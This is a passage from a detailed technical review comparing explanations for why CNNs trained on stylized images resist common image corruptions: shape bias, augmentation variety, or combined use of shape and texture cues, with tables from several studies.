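The blended network, trained at $w=0.5$, was the best of the six. Mummadi and colleagues repeated the training at 13 values of $w$ from 0, where the network trains only on stylized edge maps, to 1, where it trains only on photographs. Accuracy on corrupted images was highest at middle values of $w$ and fell towards 0 and 1. They conclude that a balance of natural detail and varied style works best.

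This curve is hard to explain by reliance on shape. The number of shape answers falls from 55 with pure stylized edges to 22 at the midpoint and 11 with pure photographs. If reliance on shape drove robustness, mixing in more of the photograph should reduce robustness. Instead, mCA rises from 71.81% to 78.96% before falling to 64.69%. The published curve shows only corruption accuracy, so how the shape count changes between those three points is unknown.

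A peak in the middle is what one would expect if useful augmentation has to be varied and also not too strange. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, gave both of these ideas a definition. The affinity of an augmentation is the accuracy of a network trained on clean data when tested on augmented pictures, minus its accuracy on clean ones:

$$\text{affinity}=A(m,D'_{\text{val}})-A(m,D_{\text{val}})$$

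Here $m$ is the network, $D_{\text{val}}$ the clean validation set and $D'_{\text{val}}$ its augmented copy. A value of zero means that the network does as well on the augmented images as on the originals, and a large negative value means that the augmented images are very unlike those it was trained on. Diversity is the final training loss with the augmentation, on the theory that more varied data is harder to fit.

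They measured 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet. Neither affinity nor diversity alone predicted which augmentations improved test accuracy, but higher affinity was better at a given diversity, and higher diversity was generally better at a given affinity. In one test, they rotated between 10% and 90% of the training images by 60 degrees. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate share, much as it does in the blending experiment. *DivAug* (2021) also reports that diversity and affinity trade off to some extent, and suggests that a balance between them may work best.

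This evidence supports the augmentation account only indirectly, because Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues were predicting accuracy on ordinary test images, not corrupted ones. It also exposes a gap in the account. Mummadi and colleagues explain their results by closeness and diversity but report no measurements of either, so the explanation can fit opposite results. The failure of edge maps can be put down to their being too far from photographs, but if they had succeeded, they could have counted as another good augmentation. Someone could fix this by computing affinity and diversity for each training set and using those two numbers to predict the order of the networks before looking at their mCA.

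The source of the styles mattered little. Mummadi and colleagues took styles from other photographs among the same 20 classes instead of from paintings, so a teapot might acquire the surface of a bell pepper. Their slides give an mCA of 77.92% for photographs restyled this way, against 77.64% with paintings. For edge maps, the figures are 70.3% and 71.81%. Evidently the range of colours and surfaces in everyday pictures is enough. This result is also consistent with the shape explanation, because a bell pepper's skin on a teapot makes texture just as useless for identifying the class as brushwork does.

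### Repeats on more classes and other networks

Mummadi and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 200 ImageNet classes, where all the networks reached about 70% accuracy on clean photographs. The network trained on photographs gave 90 shape answers on 880 cue-conflict images and had a mean corruption accuracy (mCA) of 35.8%. The network trained on stylized images gave 273 shape answers and had an mCA of 52.4%. The network trained on edge maps and then on stylized photographs gave the most shape answers, 337, but its mCA was 47.7%, lower than that of the stylized network.

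Again, more shape answers did not come with more robustness. However, this test included neither the plain edge network nor the blended one, so the two comparisons the argument depends on were made with only 20 classes. The result for the network with the mixed history is also harder to interpret, because it saw stylized pictures only in fine-tuning, while the stylized network saw them throughout training. Its lower score may simply reflect that it trained on varied styles for half as long. That would fit the augmentation account, but it would not show whether the additional reliance on shape was useless or just too weak to make up the difference.

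On the 20 classes, they also tried three other architectures and a ResNet-18 that used batch normalization, a different way of rescaling features inside the network. DenseNet-121 passes each layer's output to many later layers, and MobileNetV2 is a compact design. Each table cell gives the number of cue-conflict images, out of 400, that the network classified by shape, followed by the mCA.

| Architecture | IN | SIN | E | E-SIN | SE+IN |
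|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, batch normalization | 58 / 57.8% | 151 / 72.9% | 128 / 50.8% | 169 / 67.5% | 91 / 72.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 65 / 58.0% | 141 / 78.2% | 164 / 52.2% | 209 / 72.3% | 102 / 78.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 55 / 62.7% | 154 / 80.3% | 167 / 60.2% | 219 / 77.7% | 118 / 79.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 90 / 56.5% | 189 / 72.2% | 160 / 56.0% | 212 / 69.0% | 138 / 70.0% |

In every row, edge maps raise the shape count substantially without raising mCA above the photo network's. This is the most dependable result in the paper. In the top and bottom rows, edge maps produce fewer shape answers than stylized photographs do.

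The blended network loses its narrow lead over the stylized one, trailing it by 0.1 points on the ResNet-50, 0.9 on the ResNet-18, 1.3 on DenseNet-121 and 2.2 on MobileNetV2. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that a compact network benefits more from the stronger distortion in fully stylized pictures, but this is a guess made after seeing the result, and they don't test it separately. The gaps are small compared with the gains from both kinds of training, which range from about 13 to 20 points.

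The shape account could also explain why the table shows the blended network to be about as robust as the stylized network despite its lower shape count, if some reliance on shape helps a lot and more adds little. The blended network still gives many more shape answers than the photo network. On the ResNet-50, it has about half of the stylized network's rise in shape answers and practically all of its rise in mCA. On DenseNet-121, it has nearly two thirds of the rise in shape answers and over nine tenths of the rise in mCA. But this explanation doesn't fit the edge network, which gives plenty of shape answers and shows no gain in mCA. The case against the shape account therefore depends heavily on whether edge maps are a fair test of it.

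### Whether edge maps are a fair test

Edge maps are far from photographs. The photo-trained ResNet-18 recognised 18.5% of edge maps and 42.0% of stylized photographs, compared with about 87% of clean ones. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues call this difference in accuracy affinity, which is about −69 points for edge maps and −45 for stylized photographs. On CIFAR-10 they found several augmentations with an affinity below −15 that raised accuracy by more than two points, so training on images far from the originals can still help, but edge maps are an extreme case.

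If pretraining on such unusual images does hide a benefit from shape, the first layer is a likely place for the damage. After training on edge maps, its filters look like detectors for lines at particular angles, and they have no colour. Mummadi and colleagues then froze this layer because this preserved more shape bias. The network therefore processed photographs with filters that respond to crisp lines and are mostly insensitive to colour.

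The edge network does worst on blur, which removes crisp lines. Mummadi and colleagues report that its accuracy on blurred images is 48.07%, against 62.7% for the photo network with the same feature-altering component. On noise it is slightly ahead, at 60.65% to 59.57%. Contours survive blurring in principle, but the edge network's first layer can detect them only when they are sharp. Some of the network's failure may therefore come from how it detects shape rather than from its reliance on shape.

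With a weight of 0.01, the edge network learned almost entirely from photographs during fine-tuning, while the stylized network kept learning from stylized pictures at full weight. In the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, further training on photographs alone undid much of the gain, so the edge network may also have lost any robustness it had gained earlier. Even if it did, the result still counts against the claim that shape bias causes robustness. The edge network still had its high shape count when its robustness was measured, so if shape bias caused robustness, the network should have been robust.

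In one of two controls on DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2, Mummadi and colleagues pretrained on edge maps and then fine-tuned on photographs alone, without the lightly weighted edge maps. On DenseNet-121, this network gave about three times as many shape answers as the photo network (164 against 55), but its mCA was nearly the same (62.4% against 62.7%). On MobileNetV2, shape answers rose from 90 to 148 and mCA from 56.5% to 56.6%. The photo networks in these controls also seem to have had the feature-altering component, which makes the baseline fairer than in the main table.

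This is better evidence than the original edge network provided. The simpler reading is that a classifier gains little robustness from giving more shape answers on cue-conflict images when nothing else about its training changes. Shape could instead have helped while the odd pretraining hurt, but the harm would then have to cancel the benefit almost exactly in two quite different architectures, which seems unlikely.

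The other control blended photographs with plain edge maps instead of stylized ones. These images stay close to photographs and emphasise contours, but contain no styles. DenseNet-121 scored 65.0% with this blend, a little above the photo network's 62.7%, and 79.0% when the edge maps were stylized. MobileNetV2 scored 60.3% with plain edge maps and 70.0% with stylized ones. Staying close to photographs is clearly not enough, and the styles account for most of the improvement. Adding styles also raised the shape count, from 69 to 118 on DenseNet-121 and from 94 to 138 on MobileNetV2, so this comparison shows that style matters but not whether shape also contributes.

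Golpayegani and colleagues also criticise the edge-map method, although they agree that shape bias does not cause robustness. They argue that an edge map conveys little meaningful shape when something partly hides the object. This criticism has some merit. In a photograph of a cat behind a chair, colour and fur help to show which lines belong to the cat, while an edge map shows only a tangle of lines. They also claim, wrongly, that the evaluation covered only a few corruptions and, apart from frost, none common in nature. The mCA figures average all 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, which include snow and fog. The main text plots only Gaussian noise and frost, which may explain the mistake.

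Other ways of training with edges have had better results. In *Edges to Shapes to Concepts*, Tripathi (2023) altered training pictures so that a network has to tell relevant edges from spurious ones. This improved results by up to 28% on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks tend to get wrong, and 8.5% on ImageNet-R, a test of unfamiliar kinds of picture. Tripathi attributes the gains to increased sensitivity to shape. Neither benchmark tests common corruptions, but the gains are a reason not to conclude from one kind of edge map that edges never help.

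### How much photographs have to do with it

The augmentation account has weaker support for its requirement that altered images stay close to natural ones than for its claim about style. Adding style to edge maps raised mCA from 62.01% to 71.81%. Both networks were trained with the same light weighting, and neither network's altered images contained the texture of photographs. The gain of nearly ten points therefore came from applying varied styles to images that were far from natural.

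Mummadi and colleagues say that the highest robustness requires adding the photograph back in, and their blended network is another seven points better than the stylized-edge network. But they list only the unblended edge maps, plain and stylized, among the images whose loss they cut to one hundredth. If the blended images kept their full weight, the blended network learned from varied styles for all 150 passes, and the stylized-edge network for only about half of them. The seven points could reflect this extra exposure as much as the natural texture. Training both networks under the same weighting would help separate the two explanations, though at full weight the stylized edge maps would lower accuracy on clean photographs, and the networks would no longer be matched on that measure.

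The small size of the main data set is less of a concern for the negative result about shape. Golpayegani and colleagues count 110 classes in full ImageNet that map onto "dog", and fine detail of the coat may help to tell them apart. The 20-class set has one breed, the German shepherd. Outlines are very useful for telling a German shepherd from a trolley bus, so if anything this test should have favoured a network that relies on shape. The size of the benefit from stylization is harder to generalize to full ImageNet. Stylization added 13 points of mCA on 20 classes and 16.6 on 200, while a ResNet-50 trained jointly on all 1,000 classes gained about six in the work of Geirhos and colleagues, which used a different training schedule.

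None of these experiments produced a network that became much more robust while giving about as many shape answers as the photo network. The edge networks are strong evidence that relying on shape is not enough, but it could still help once the training images are varied, so the results don't establish that it is "only a byproduct". The most robust network in the main experiment was the blended one, which gave twice as many shape answers as the photo network and still gave 13 texture answers.

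## The case for relying on both shape and texture

A third explanation of robustness is that Mummadi and colleagues' blended network benefits from still using texture. When a corruption spoils one cue, a network that can use both can rely on the other. Training a network to use shape alone removes its use of texture, which might have helped. Stylized training would then help by adding shape to the cues an ordinary network already uses, and would stop helping once the network no longer used texture. That would explain why Geirhos and colleagues' network with a shape bias of 81% had an ordinary mCE.

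Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* that it is hard to tell a lemon from an orange without texture, or a lion from a tabby cat without shape. Their shape-biased network mistook a fur coat for a poncho and their texture-biased network mistook it for an Egyptian cat, while a network trained on both cues identified it correctly. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) likewise treats shape and texture as capturing different information about an image.

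These photographs are clean, though. Fog or noise may obscure the texture that distinguishes a lemon from an orange, so the claim about robustness needs separate evidence.

### Training on images with two labels

Li and colleagues use a second training photograph as the style, where Geirhos and colleagues used a painting. They draw two photographs at random, say a chimpanzee and a lemon, and use AdaIN at half strength ($\alpha=0.5$) to give the chimpanzee the surface of the lemon. A painting has no ImageNet class, so Stylized-ImageNet can reward only shape. The lemon does have one, so the new image can carry either label or a mixture:

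$$\tilde{y}=\gamma\,y_s+(1-\gamma)\,y_t$$

Here $y_s$ is the label of the picture that supplied the shape, $y_t$ is the label of the picture that supplied the texture, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two labels. They use $\gamma=0.8$, so the correct answer for this image is 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. They generate the images during training, so the network is continually trained on new combinations.

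The network trains on these images and ordinary photographs together. Batch normalization rescales each feature by its mean and spread, which differ between stylized images and photographs, so Li and colleagues use separate normalization layers for each kind of image. Both kinds share all the filters. At test time, they use only the normalization layers for photographs, even when the test images are corrupted, so what the network learned from stylized images can help only through the shared filters.

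On ImageNet-C, this training lowers mCE from 75.0 to 67.5 for a ResNet-50, from 69.8 to 62.2 for a ResNet-101 and from 67.2 to 58.9 for a ResNet-152. Clean accuracy rises by 0.5 to 1.2 points. The ResNet-50's improvement of 7.5 is close to the 7.4 that Geirhos and colleagues obtained by training on photographs and Stylized-ImageNet together, but their network lost 1.5 points of clean accuracy. The comparison is rough because the training schedules differ, but it suggests that the second label helps clean accuracy more than robustness.

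### The same images with different labels

Besides using mixed labels, Li and colleagues trained networks on the same kind of stylized images with only the shape label or only the texture label. The images stay the same and only the cue that training rewards changes, whereas the edge maps and stylized photographs used by Mummadi and colleagues also differed in many other ways. If seeing varied images is enough to make a network robust, all three kinds of label should work equally well. If robustness comes from relying on shape, the shape labels should work best. If it comes from having both cues available, the mixed labels should work best.

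In tests by Li and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained with shape labels recognised 27.9% of a set of sketches, one trained with texture labels recognised 24.3%, and one trained with both recognised 28.4%. The network trained with both also classified textures better than the shape-label network. Li and colleagues did not publish ImageNet-C scores for the two networks trained with only one type of label.

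*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports the missing scores. Its sketch results for the three networks match the earlier ones to the first decimal, so they are very probably the same networks. Its corruption score is the average accuracy over 19 corruptions (the usual 15 plus four more), so it is not an mCE.

| Labels on the stylized images | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Points lost | Shape bias |
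|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stylized images | 76.15% | 41.12% | 35.03 | 21% |
| Texture only | 75.27% | 41.82% | 33.45 | 20% |
| Shape only | 76.21% | 47.60% | 28.61 | 28% |
| Both | 76.89% | 48.28% | 28.61 | 26% |

Exposure to varied pictures is not enough to make a network more robust. The network with texture labels saw the same variety of pictures as the other two and gained only 0.7 points. Even that gain may not be real, because it is measured against the ready-made ResNet-50 in the first row, and the baseline that Li and colleagues trained themselves was probably a little more robust.

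A defender of the augmentation account can reasonably reply that augmentation trains a network to ignore whatever changes while the label stays the same. This means colour and grain when images are labelled by shape, and layout when they are labelled by texture. The reply narrows the account, since the images must now vary in the right properties. It also brings the account closer to the shape explanation, although a network could learn to ignore grain without relying much more on contours.

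The shape bias scores don't fit the shape explanation well. Shape labels raised shape bias by only seven points and accuracy on corrupted images by 6.5 points, whereas training on Stylized-ImageNet alone raised shape bias by nearly 60 points and left average accuracy on corrupted images about the same.

The two-cue explanation depends on the 0.68-point difference between the last two rows of the table. The network with both labels also leads by 0.68 points on clean photographs, so corruption lowers both networks' accuracy by the same amount. The lead is also small enough to be chance. For eight training runs of the two-label method, *BiasBed* (2022) reports accuracies from 48.9% to 49.6% on one set of distorted photographs, a range about as large as the lead.

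With $\gamma=0.8$, the mixed label is mostly a shape label, so it may be unreasonable to expect a large difference. Li and colleagues varied $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 and found that clean accuracy peaked at 0.7, but they don't report how accuracy on corrupted images changes with $\gamma$. It would be much better evidence if that accuracy also peaked clearly at an intermediate value, and did so over several runs.

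They also averaged the predictions of the shape-label and texture-label networks. If the two cues protect against different failures, the pair should be more robust than either network alone. The pair was slightly more accurate than the two-label network on clean photographs, at 77.2% against 76.9%, but its mCE was worse, at 68.6 against 67.5. The shape-label network alone has an mCE of about 68.4, based on a very rough conversion from the accuracies in the table. Adding the texture network seems to have helped with clean photographs but not with corrupted ones.

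### Corruptions that favour texture

An average over corruptions could hide the benefit of texture if texture helps with some and hurts with others. In *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) looked at the corruptions one by one. They chose 128 ImageNet classes, half animals and half man-made objects, and trained two ResNet-50s. For the shape-biased network, they replaced about half the training photographs with edge maps or with maps of the least repetitive parts of the image. They took their measure of repetition from informative dropout, a training method that suppresses repetitive texture. For the texture-biased network, they replaced about half the photographs with patch-shuffled versions.

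| Corruption | Shape-biased network | Texture-biased network |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, average of three | 30.0% | 20.1% |
| Weather, average of four | 54.8% | 44.6% |
| Contrast, pixelation and JPEG, average | 55.5% | 50.4% |
| Defocus blur | 42.4% | 42.7% |
| Motion blur | 45.1% | 46.1% |
| Glass blur | 37.2% | 39.9% |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6% | 60.5% |
| Zoom blur | 44.2% | 50.8% |

The shape-biased network is more accurate than the texture-biased one on ten of the fifteen corruptions, often by about ten points. The texture-biased network does better on the other five, which are the four blurs and elastic distortion, though its lead on defocus blur is negligible. Qiu and colleagues explain that blurring and stretching change an object's shape more than its texture.

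That explanation is plausible for elastic distortion, which bends contours, but blur also removes fine texture, so the cues that survive it are probably coarser. To make texture pictures, Qiu and colleagues cut photographs into grids of 4 by 4, 8 by 8 or 16 by 16. In a standard 224-pixel picture, a piece from the coarsest grid is 56 pixels wide, large enough to hold a cat's face. Some of what they count as texture is therefore colour and the shape of parts.

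The choice of grid also affects Qiu and colleagues' finding that texture is the better cue for animals and shape for man-made objects. Among networks trained on both groups, those shown only texture recognised 26% of corrupted animals and those shown only shape recognised 24%. For man-made objects, the figures were 20% and 33%. Shape's advantage for objects is large, but texture's advantage for animals is small and depends on the grid. In their breakdown, networks trained on the coarsest pieces recognised 33% of corrupted animals, and those trained on the finest recognised only 21%. The two kinds of shape picture gave 29% and 23%.

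They repeated the comparison with AugMix, a method that applies random sequences of simple changes to training pictures. One network trained only with changes to colour and tone, which should make it rely more on shape. Another trained only with shifts, shears and rotations, which should make it rely more on texture. The second network again did better on every type of blur and on elastic distortion, by as much as 16 points on motion blur.

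A third network trained with all the alterations had the highest average, 61.5%, compared with 58.1% and 55.4% for the two specialised networks. It was the best of the three on five corruptions, including snow and all three kinds of noise, and tied for best on two. One of the specialised networks did better on the other eight. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a fixed mixture of cues helps when both remain usable but can hurt when one becomes misleading.

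### Weighting the cues for each image

Their remedy is a network called STAR that weights the cues separately for every image. Its shared layers feed three small classifiers, or heads, one trained with the colour alterations, one with the spatial alterations and one with both. After these have trained for 100 passes over the data, a fourth head trains for another 20 passes and learns how to weight the three heads' outputs, which are then combined into the final prediction.

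STAR has an mCE of 57.4, against 79.2 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on the same 128 classes. A control with the same architecture, but with all three heads trained with the full set of alterations, reached 60.7. Of the 21.8-point improvement, 18.5 points therefore come with augmentation and the extra heads, and 3.3 with separating the cues between the heads.

Those 3.3 points come mostly from the corruptions where the two-cue explanation predicts an improvement. STAR's error scores are about five to eight points lower than the control's on each blur and hardly different on noise. On blurred images the network gives its largest average weight, 0.45, to the texture head, and on pixelated images it gives 0.50 to the shape head. Pixelation has the largest improvement, 11 points. On elastic distortion, however, where texture should also help, STAR and the control have the same score. Specialised heads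 also add very little on CIFAR-10-C, where accuracy averages 81.7% over three architectures, against 81.5% for the control.

### Two cues or more variety

Unlike its two rivals, the two-cue explanation predicts that the best cue depends on the corruption, and that a network that loses access to texture does worse where contours are unreliable. If shape is simply the more stable cue, a shape-biased network should not fall behind on blur. If the robustness comes from augmentation, a network should do best on corruptions that resemble the alterations it trained on, whichever cue those alterations favour.

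The first and last of these are hard to separate in Qiu and colleagues' results because, as they note, blurred and stretched pictures may be closer to the texture-biased network's training images. The same goes for AugMix, where the network trained on changes of colour and tone leads by 24 points on reduced contrast. That network may rely more on shape, but it was also trained on pictures with altered contrast.

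Qiu and colleagues' comparison with Stylized-ImageNet training is a useful check, because stylization pushes a network towards shape without training it on blurred images. If that push were harmful, the harm should appear on blur and elastic distortion. The network trained on stylized images had lower error than the ordinarily trained one on defocus, glass and motion blur and on elastic distortion (68.2 against 79.5). Only zoom blur got worse, with error rising from 78.8 to 84.0. A supporter of the two-cue explanation could say that the network still used texture, since its accuracy on clean images was almost unchanged, but Qiu and colleagues did not measure its use of texture.

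Rewarding both cues may also be just another augmentation. Li and colleagues say their method can be viewed that way and describe it as a special case of Mixup, which averages two photographs pixel by pixel and mixes their labels in the same proportion. Mixup doesn't separate shape from texture, yet it lowered mCE from 79.2 to 71.0 in Qiu and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues answer that their method still helps on top of existing augmentations. Adding it to CutMix, which pastes a piece of one photograph into another, lowered a larger network's mCE by a further 5.9 points. But their method adds new pictures along with the second label, so the result does not isolate the benefit of using both cues.

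The two explanations may be partly compatible, since varied training could work by training a network to use more cues. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested networks on photographs that had been cut into a 6 by 6 grid of patches and shuffled. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 28% of its accuracy, and one trained with a modern recipe kept 62%. They suggest that stronger augmentation, along with longer training and other changes, may encourage networks to use a broader range of features. However, the test removed cues from otherwise clean pictures, and the modern recipe changed several things at once.

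To test whether the texture label itself matters, one could train a network on images like the chimpanzee with the lemon's surface, but give the remaining 20% of the label to a random class instead of lemon. If that network were as robust as the one trained with the lemon label, the benefit would come from softer labels and varied pictures, and the two-cue explanation would lose its most direct support.

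## Whether the tests measure reliance on shape

All three explanations draw on scores meant to measure how much a network relies on shape. If those scores measure something else, each explanation loses part of its evidence. The choice of score also changes which network counts as the most shape-based, even when the images and the networks' answers are the same.

### Shape bias and shape count give different rankings

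Mummadi and colleagues published counts of shape and texture answers for their six main networks, but not shape bias. The table gives the shape bias calculated from those counts, with a 95% interval to show the uncertainty due to chance. The last three columns rank the networks, with 1 for the most shape-based or most robust.

| Training images | Shape bias | 95% interval | Rank by shape bias | Rank by shape count | Rank by mCA |
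|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized photographs | 94% | 82–98% | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 93% | 84–97% | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Stylized edge maps | 90% | 80–95% | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Edge maps | 75% | 63–84% | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 63% | 46–77% | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Photographs only | 22% | 13–35% | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The stylized network ranks first by shape bias but only fourth by shape count, because it gave the texture answer on two of the 100 images and neither answer on 64. Mummadi and colleagues claim that the edge network is more shape-biased than the stylized one but less robust. That claim therefore holds only when the networks are ranked by shape count.

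The two main comparisons, edge maps against photographs and blended images against stylized ones, hold under either score, and the intervals don't overlap in either pair. The gap between the edge and photo networks is smaller when both have the component that randomly alters feature statistics. A photo network with that component gave 18 shape answers and 20 texture answers, a shape bias of 47%.

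Across the six networks, the correlation with mCA is about 0.4 for shape bias and about zero for shape count. With only six networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 before chance becomes an unlikely cause, so 0.4 gives little support to the shape explanation. It also falls to about zero when the photo network, which is low on both shape bias and mCA, is excluded.

A hundred images are also too few to rank the top three networks, whose shape biases lie within about four points of each other. The intervals in the table are probably too narrow, because the images come from only five categories, with 20 images each, and so aren't independent. The larger set of 400 images gives a firmer count, with 193 shape answers from the edge network and 156 from the stylized network, so the edge network probably does lead by shape count. That set can't be used to rank the networks by shape bias, because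 a texture answer isn't possible for most of its images.

Patch shuffling also sometimes ranks networks differently from the shape count. On the ResNet-18 with batch normalization, the stylized network gave more shape answers than the edge network (151 against 128). But when Mummadi and colleagues cut photographs into pieces and shuffled them, the edge network's accuracy fell further, which suggests by that test that it depends more on shape. Its accuracy fell to 39.0% with 16 pieces and 9.5% with 64, compared with 47.7% and 19.6% for the stylized network. On MobileNetV2 the stylized network again gave more shape answers, and the two tests rank the networks differently only with 16 pieces, where the difference is about 12 photographs out of 700.

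One possible reason for the disagreement is that shuffling adds straight seams to a picture. A network trained on line drawings may be unusually sensitive to false lines, and would then do badly on shuffled pictures even if it made little use of the layout of parts.

### Whether stylized training only teaches resistance to style transfer

Style transfer produces both the cue-conflict test images and the stylized training images. A network trained on a million stylized photographs may learn to ignore the textures that style transfer adds. It would then give few texture answers on the cue-conflict test, and so get a high shape bias, without using an object's overall shape any more than before.

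Geirhos and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They made the training images with AdaIN and the test images with a different method, so the network can't just have learned AdaIN's quirks. But both methods treat style as statistics of a trained network's feature maps, with positions discarded, so a network that had learned to ignore changes in such statistics might well be unaffected by both.

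The group's second test, with silhouettes filled with texture, is better evidence. It gave a similar result without style transfer, so familiarity with style transfer is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But a silhouette also has local pieces of outline, such as the point of an ear, and a network could classify the image from one of these without using the overall shape.

Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on photographs and trained it further on stylized images, changing only the scale and offset that its normalization layers apply to each feature. The filters stayed fixed, so the network could not learn new contour detectors. Shape answers still rose from 63 to 130 out of 400, and texture answers fell from 39 to 13 out of 100. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that ordinary training already produces shape-based features but gives them little weight. The result also fits the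 circularity objection. AdaIN stylizes images by changing the scale and offset of each feature, so the network may have learned to compensate for those changes.

### Tests of how the parts fit together

A better test of overall shape would keep an object's parts the same and change only their arrangement. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) found in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* that networks trained to recognise objects can encode short pieces of edge and the relations between them, but are not very sensitive to how these fit together as a whole.

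In 2022 Nicholas Baker and James Elder cut silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half, rejoined it and tested networks on the result. A bear, for example, kept its head and legs but no longer had a bear's outline. According to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), changes to training and architecture meant to make networks more brain-like did not make them sensitive to how the parts were arranged. Citing this study, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Holistic Vision in Deep Neural Networks* that even networks with a shape bias, such as those of Geirhos and colleagues, struggle to process such arrangements. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out two weaknesses of the test in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Flipping half of a symmetrical object changes nothing,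 and black silhouettes can hide small differences in arrangement.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, directly tested the network that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on stylized images. For each of 2,400 ImageNet photographs, they generated two scrambled versions by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the style statistics matched the photograph's. A scrambled owl still has feathers and perhaps an eye, but they are in the wrong places. The network's choice among the three pictures is the one whose final features differ most from those of the other two. The correct choice is the intact photograph, and guessing would be right a third of the time.

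| Network or group | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet alone | 52.6% |
| ResNet-50 trained on photographs | 69.4% |
| ResNet-50 trained on photographs and stylized images | 73.3% |
| People | 85.5% |

The network with the highest shape bias was much worse at this than an ordinary network. Wen and colleagues also mapped which pixels most affected the output of a network trained on both kinds of image. These pixels were often concentrated in a small part that survives repainting, such as an owl's eye. This agrees with the earlier result that BagNet-33, which uses only small patches, can classify almost half of the stylized images.

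The 3.9-point gain from adding stylized images to photographs is harder to interpret because it may come from differences in the training recipe. Wen and colleagues used a ready-made network as the baseline and trained the other one themselves with different software.

They also trained a network to put scrambled pictures into classes of their own. Its score on the new test rose to 98.6%, while its accuracy on stylized images barely changed, from 26.1% to 24.9%. Stylized training instead doubled accuracy on stylized images and barely changed the score on the new test. Wen and colleagues conclude that resisting style transfer and perceiving global structure are separate abilities. Stylized training clearly teaches the first, but the 98.6% is weak evidence about the second, because the network had practised on the kind of picture in the test. It may have learned to spot flaws that the scrambling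 leaves behind. A transformer trained to fill in missing patches scored 93.7%, higher than people did, which also suggests that a network can do well on the test without seeing the whole shape.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues test networks without using scrambled pictures. They use an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network scores only if it recognises both pictures in the pair. There are nine categories, so guessing would get both right about once in 81 attempts. Suppressing texture can't raise the score, because the two pictures contain identical pieces.

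An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 16.7% of the pairs, and the best transformers came close to human scores. Doshi and colleagues found that stylized training raised shape bias greatly but had little or no effect on this score, even though the generator's prompt asked for paintings, which should have helped a network trained on painted images. The test could have missed a small gain, though, because it appears to contain only 72 pairs, of which the ResNet-50 recognised 12. This count is inferred from the scores quoted in the paper, which are all multiples of 1/72.

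Across 86 networks, accuracy on noisy pictures correlated more strongly with the anagram score (0.81) than with shape bias (0.62). This gives some support to the idea that perceiving whole shapes goes with robustness. But the top scorers were mostly large transformers trained without labels or on pictures paired with text, so either their training or their size might explain the robustness. The correlation also can't explain why stylized training helps, because that training seems to leave the anagram score roughly unchanged.

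### Problems with the cue-conflict images

Burgert and colleagues make three criticisms of the original test. First, the texture in a cue-conflict image includes colour and bits of contour. For example, a boat with the texture of chairs contains recognisable pieces of chair. Second, style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so there is more texture than shape to detect. Third, the people in the original study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

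The objection about icons affects only the comparison with people. Background texture may exaggerate how strongly networks prefer texture, but it is the same for every network, so it doesn't explain why stylized training changes the score. The stylized network also favoured shape when tested on silhouettes filled with texture, which had no texture in the background. The first criticism, that a "texture" answer may be a response to local shape, is the most damaging.

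Kim and colleagues measured how legible cue-conflict images are by asking 88 people to identify the shape or the texture. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. Some shapes are lost too, such as that of a keyboard covered in elephant skin. They also found that networks that do well on the shapes in cue-conflict images tend to do well on edge drawings, but not particularly on silhouettes. The test therefore seems to measure mostly the use of local contours.

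Measured shape bias also depends on which answers are allowed. When Kim and colleagues allowed all the ImageNet classes, the answers from ordinary convolutional networks matched the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%. When they allowed only a preselected set of classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. Those averages imply a shape bias of about 16% under the first rule and 40% under the second, for the same networks.

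Kim and colleagues' own test has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Each picture shows one cue as cleanly as possible. A network scores 1 if it ranks the right class first among all the classes, 1/2 if it ranks it second, 1/3 if third and so on. Shape and texture are scored separately, so a network can't improve its shape score by getting worse at texture. Agreement among people was 0.98 for the shapes and 0.80 for the textures. Kim and colleagues report that the new test reflects the effects of shape-focused training more consistently than the old one.

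### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues prefer to weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy the network loses. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, global shape by shuffling the pieces of a 3 by 3 grid, local shape by shuffling the pieces of a 6 by 6 grid, and colour by converting the picture to grey. They tested networks and 20 people on 800 photographs in 16 categories. The table gives the accuracy that remained as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

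| Weakened cue | ResNet-50 with basic training | People |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 92% | 100% |
| Global shape | 83% | 97% |
| Texture | 80% | 98% |
| Local shape | 28% | 76% |

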